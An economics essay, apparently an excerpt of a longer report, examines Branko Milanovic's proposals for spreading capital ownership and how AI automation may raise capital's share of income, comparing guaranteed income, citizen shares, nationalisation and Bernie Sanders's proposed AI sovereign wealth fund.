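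An inheritance is a fairly good model for a capital grant, since both are lump sums that people can spend. But most heirs are middle-aged, while the grants Milanovic proposed in his 2018 essay would go to young adults. A 20-year-old might spend the money on training and gain labour income instead of capital income, or might spend it faster than an older heir would.

Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström (2018), in *Inheritance and Wealth Inequality*, also used Swedish registers and found that inheritances reduce relative wealth inequality at first. They add that an inheritance tax, which Milanovic would use to pay for the grants, can by itself increase relative inequality among heirs, because poorer heirs depend more on what they inherit. Paying out the revenue equally can more than make up for this. The grants are therefore essential to the proposal, and exempting small inheritances from the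 tax would avoid much of the problem.

Governments have several ways to slow the return of ownership to the rich. Milanovic's grants would go to each new generation, so ownership would not depend on the first recipients keeping their shares. A high inheritance tax would take back part of what the rich had bought from recipients. A ban on selling would be more direct, and some people now propose one for shares in AI companies. But it would hurt a family that needs money urgently, and it would force ESOP members to keep their savings in one firm.

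Collective ownership prevents individuals from selling the shares, but it can fail for political reasons. Sweden's social-democratic government set up wage-earner funds in 1983, through which trade unions controlled shares in companies. Rothstein writes that even most blue-collar workers opposed the funds, because they did not clearly improve an individual worker's finances or influence. A conservative-led government abolished them in 1992. The British Labour Party's plan for employee trusts, which Milanovic called very similar to his own proposal, would face the same danger if workers saw little benefit from it. People who own shares individually have more reason to defend them, though they can also sell them.

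### Passing the laws

The inheritance tax is the measure wealthy donors are most likely to block, because it takes the most from the people with the most influence. Milanovic told ProMarket that only broad political participation would get such laws passed, but he didn't explain how voters would overcome that influence.

Trump accounts suggest that grants are much easier to pass when rich people do not have to pay for them. In 2023 Democrats Cory Booker and Ayanna Pressley proposed giving every American child $1,000 at birth. ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that their bill never got out of committee. In 2025 a Republican Congress passed a similar grant, and Booker supported it. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, called it "one of the best things" Trump had done.

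Balingit (2026), in *As the president touts Trump Accounts, some families are still waiting*, reports that some supporters of the accounts hope wider share ownership will make higher taxes less popular and weaken the democratic socialists, who want to tax corporations and the wealthy more. Employee ownership also appeals to some owners of capital. According to Rothstein, many owners of small and medium-sized companies are glad to sell to their employees when they retire, often because their heirs don't want the business.

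Politicians can probably pass the parts of Milanovic's programme that hand out capital, at least in small amounts. The part that reduces the largest fortunes, which would also fund grants big enough to matter, has no such support among the rich. Congress will soon have to return to the subject because the $1,000 payments expire at the end of 2028, and Primack thinks it may make the payment scheme more progressive.

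## Ownership, guaranteed income or nationalisation as answers to AI

In *Capitalism, Alone*, Milanovic argues that the fear of machines causing mass unemployment is largely misplaced, because nobody can foresee the jobs and wants a new technology will create. He is also sceptical of a universal basic income. In his 2026 essays on AI, he takes lasting unemployment more seriously and considers guaranteed income and nationalisation as well as wider ownership.

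### Whether profits could survive full automation

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, Milanovic asks what would happen if machines did nearly all the work. He starts with Marx, who thought that all profit comes from labour. Capitalists spend c on machinery and materials and v on wages. Workers produce a surplus s beyond their wages, and the profit rate is

$$\frac{s}{c+v}$$

Suppose the surplus always equals the wage bill. If capitalists spend 80 on machinery and 20 on wages, the profit rate is 20 percent. If they spend 98 on machinery and 2 on wages, it is 2 percent. With no workers, the rate would be zero and nobody would invest.

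Milanovic thinks a second, labour-intensive sector could prevent this. Automation may increase demand for work that people do better than machines, or that customers value because a person does it, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking and very good teaching. Suppose this sector spends 20 on machinery and 80 on wages, while an automated sector spends 98 on machinery and 2 on wages. Together they produce a surplus of 82 on capital of 200. Investors move their money to wherever it earns more, so prices adjust until both sectors earn 41 percent, even though the automated sector employs almost nobody.

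Milanovic reaches a similar conclusion using mainstream economics. If nobody earns wages, it is unclear who will buy what the machines produce. Profits therefore depend on either a growing labour-intensive sector or "massive redistribution to people who do not work".

The Marxist version relies on a theory of value that most economists reject, and the mainstream version leaves out capital owners' spending. One reader replied to the essay that, according to the economist Michał Kalecki, profits equal investment plus capitalists' consumption, so an economy could stay profitable by producing for the rich. That economy would be extremely unequal, but capitalism would not need redistribution to survive.

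The economist Philip Trammell examines whether demand for human work would last in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a simple formula for how much satisfaction people get from machine-made goods (K) and human work (L):

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, but each additional machine-made good adds less than the one before. If the quantity of labour stays at 1 while capital grows from 2 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 12 to 52 to 99 percent. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore keep labour's share of income high.

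Trammell doubts this will happen. Enjoying a human performance takes time, which people may prefer to spend on something better that machines provide. Inventors also keep creating new products, so people don't tire of machine-made goods as a whole. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today as rival drinks multiplied. He concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it, though he accepts that people may always prefer to watch human athletes. If he is right, Milanovic's second sector would only delay the need for redistribution.

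### A society of four classes

In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* (August 2026), Milanovic argues that AI will almost certainly raise capital's share of income. Companies will use more capital, and he expects the average return on it to stay about the same. The return could fall if companies invest so much in AI that capital grows faster than profits. But AI would also make some older capital worthless, which would ruin its owners and raise the average return on the remaining capital.

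He expects four classes to emerge in rich countries:

- The surplus population has no work, because AI has made its skills useless or because retraining would take five years or more. It lives on a minimum payment for life and is kept quiet with cheap streamed entertainment.
- Service workers do jobs that AI cannot yet do. They earn low to moderate wages and could lose their jobs at any time.
- The homoploutic, who are near the top in both labour and capital income, make up about 3 percent of Americans today. They can use both incomes to buy shares in the most profitable companies, so this class may grow.
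- The extremely rich could number in the thousands and have great political influence.

Milanovic compares this to pre-industrial societies, which had no large middle class. He thinks a surplus population of 15 or 20 percent of the labour force would be politically dangerous, especially if some of the very rich tried to lead it against the others.

Milanovic cautions that AI may disappoint and that economists can't predict the effects of such a general technology. He thinks it likely but not certain that inequality would rise if a larger share of income went to capital, because AI might also raise the capital income of people in the middle. He is surer that job losses would increase inequality, since state payments would be much lower than the wages they replaced.

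Capital's share of income could rise without creating a large surplus population. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) points out that data centres need vast amounts of capital but few workers, and that they draw investment away from housing and manufacturing. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a more extreme future, in which machines can do everything workers do. They argue that capital has needed labour until now, so when owners accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. In the future they describe, they expect this limit to disappear and nearly all income to go to the owners of capital.

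If all Americans held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would then rise to about 75, the current figure for wealth. The highest income Gini on record is 63, in South Africa in 2014. The actual figure could be higher than 75, because AI will probably benefit shares more than ordinary houses, and the Gini for share ownership is above 90. The gap would keep growing if the rich saved more and earned higher returns, partly by investing in private companies that small savers cannot buy into.

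Trammell and Patel propose progressive taxes on capital, heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. These proposals are close to Milanovic's inheritance tax and capital grants, though Trammell and Patel start from a far more extreme forecast.

### Milanovic's three answers

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (14 September 2026), Milanovic set out three ways to deal with a higher capital share and a surplus population.

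The first is a guaranteed minimum income for people who lose their jobs to AI. It would send money directly to those who need it most and would not depend on any company's profits. Milanovic thinks it may solve the economic problem but cause psychological or social ones. In the August essay he calls it naive to believe that money alone would make people without work happy. A payment limited to the jobless would also not help workers whose wages stagnate, and if Krugman is right, most people who lose from AI will be such workers.

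Branko Milanovic's second proposal is to spread ownership, for example by giving every citizen non-resellable shares in the top AI companies. The shares would go to people with and without jobs, and their income would rise as AI profits rose. If people at all income levels own capital, an increase in capital's share of national income need not increase inequality.

The ban on resale differs from Milanovic's ESOP proposal, which let workers sell their shares when they left the company. He does not explain the change, but a ban would stop poorer owners from gradually selling to richer ones, which is how shares and inheritances often become concentrated again. Trammell and Patel likewise suggest that governments may have to limit how quickly people spend their wealth.

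A ban on selling would also make the shares less useful to their owners. A family could not sell them to pay a debt or to spread its savings beyond a few companies in one industry. The shares would be worth only the dividends they paid. Milanovic does not say whether people could leave their shares to their children, or whether citizens born later would get shares too. Without a rule for later generations, ownership would again depend on inheritance.

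The third answer is to nationalise the AI companies, put their profits in a sovereign fund and pay the proceeds to all citizens. Milanovic's main reason is safety. People who build AI say that competition is so intense, and the possible gains so large, that nobody has the time or interest to examine potentially catastrophic consequences. He argues that the more someone believes AI could cause unpredictable harm, the stronger the case for state control.

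Milanovic considers personal share ownership and nationalisation similar in how they distribute income. If the same companies pay the same profits to the same citizens, it makes little difference whether the money comes through personal shares or a state fund. But nationalisation gives the state control of the companies, whereas no outside body controls them under personal share ownership.

This assumes the state obtains the companies cheaply. If it paid their full market price, taxpayers would have to cover the cost first, and the former owners would remain just as rich. Nationalisation also gives politicians control of both a powerful technology and the citizens' dividend. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to spread power widely. People who fear concentrated political power have a reason to prefer personal shares, though fear of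 a race between companies would be a reason to prefer state control.

### American proposals and the size of a dividend

American politicians were discussing public stakes in AI before Milanovic wrote his September post. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would receive the shares and could not sell them. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value on dividends and on services such as health care and housing.

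The president would appoint a seven-member board to run the fund, subject to Senate confirmation. Sanders wants the board to use the fund's votes to block AI developments that would harm people, including some that would eliminate many jobs. His plan combines a citizens' dividend with much of the control that Milanovic associates with nationalisation, but leaves half of each company privately owned.

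When Sanders released the text, the bill had no number, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The general idea has wider support. President Trump said the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order in May 2026 that, according to the commentary site ZNetwork, directs the state to explore severance standards, worker ownership and what Newsom calls universal basic capital. The order does not itself give anyone shares.

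The size of a citizen's dividend depends on the stake and on how much profit the companies pay out:

$$\text{dividend per person} = \frac{\text{share given} \times \text{distributed profit}}{\text{number of citizens}}$$

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. This matches Sanders's estimate of about $1,000 per person, but paying this out would leave almost nothing for health care or housing.

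Because the fund could not sell shares, the $350 billion would have to come from dividends. If the fund held a half stake, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledges that many of them are not profitable yet. The table shows illustrative dividends for other stakes and payouts.

| Profit the companies pay out each year | Dividend per person from a 10 percent stake | Dividend per person from a 50 percent stake |
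|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $15 | $74 |
| $700 billion | $206 | $1,029 |
| $3.4 trillion | $1,000 | $5,000 |

A thousand dollars a year is more capital income than most Americans now receive, but it would not replace a lost wage. If the government gave the same $350 billion only to people who had lost their jobs, and they made up 15 percent of a US labour force of about 170 million, each would receive almost $14,000. Public ownership could help to pay for a guaranteed income, but it could not replace one until AI profits were far larger.

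### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

The economist Brian Albrecht replies to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may raise the capital share, but thinks the share could stop rising at, say, 60 or 70 percent. Rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent, new equipment must earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. For nearly all income to go to capital, returns would have to stay that high however much capital people accumulated. This objection doesn't undermine Milanovic's argument, which requires only that the capital share rise.

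Albrecht's objection to taxing capital is more relevant to Milanovic. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax and the government taxes capital income at 20 percent, an investment must earn 5 percent before tax, so nobody makes the investments that would have earned between 4 and 5. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages fall. Albrecht adds that the capital stock shrinks more when firms can switch more easily between workers and machines. An agreement between countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

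In the extreme case where savers refuse any return below 4 percent, total wages fall by at least as much as the tax raises, so workers as a group would not gain even if they received all the revenue. People without jobs would gain, since they have no wages to lose, and so might low-paid workers if everyone received the same amount. The objection is weaker in a society with a large surplus population than in today's economy.

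A one-time transfer of shares would not undo the investment AI companies have already made in data centres. Unlike a yearly tax, it would discourage new investment only if investors expected the government to do it again. But today's top AI companies may not be on top in twenty years, so a government that wanted citizens to keep their stake in the industry might have to repeat the transfer.

Milanovic already supports inheritance tax, which may harm investment less than taxing the capital of living people. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it would do less to discourage saving.

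### What AI would leave of the education remedy

Milanovic's original programme relied on better public education as well as wider ownership. In September 2026 he and Nils Gilman, who had interviewed him about the book, published *The End Of Upward Mobility* in the magazine Noema. They write that managers became capitalists themselves, rather than replacing them as the political theorist James Burnham predicted in 1941. They argue that AI is about to test this homoploutic class by changing the relationship between capital and labour.

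The class's capital income gives it good protection if AI reduces the value of elite skills. *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of the essay, puts that income in 2022 at about $20,500 per person, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. These families would lose part of their salaries but keep their capital income, while a new graduate from a poor family would have only the devalued skills. Opening elite universities to more people would then do less for social mobility, because a degree would lead less reliably to a salary from which a graduate could build up capital.

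Some evidence suggests that AI narrows differences in skill. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes research on more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 15 percent on average, and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. In a separate randomised experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. These studies measure performance at particular tasks, so they don't show what will happen to wages or to the most prestigious professions. But they suggest that AI could do some of the equalising that Milanovic wanted from schools, although Leigh expects capital to gain most.

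Making wages more equal also reduces overall inequality less when wages are a smaller share of income. In a rough calculation using the formula in Milanovic's 2017 chapter and his estimates for rich countries, lowering the Gini for labour income by 10 points reduces the overall Gini by about 4.2 points if labour receives 70 percent of income, but by 3 points if it receives 50 percent. Krugman summarises the same shift in a subtitle in *The New Inequality* (2026): "Goodbye, returns to education. Hello, concentrated ownership of capital".

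Education would still help people get the jobs that remain. In his essay on automation and profits, Milanovic expects some workers to need higher skills than today, because customers will pay for human work only if it is better than what AI produces or if they value the human element. In the August sketch, however, most people who still have jobs are service workers on low to moderate wages. Better schools could help some of them get the best-paid human work but would not give the rest any capital.
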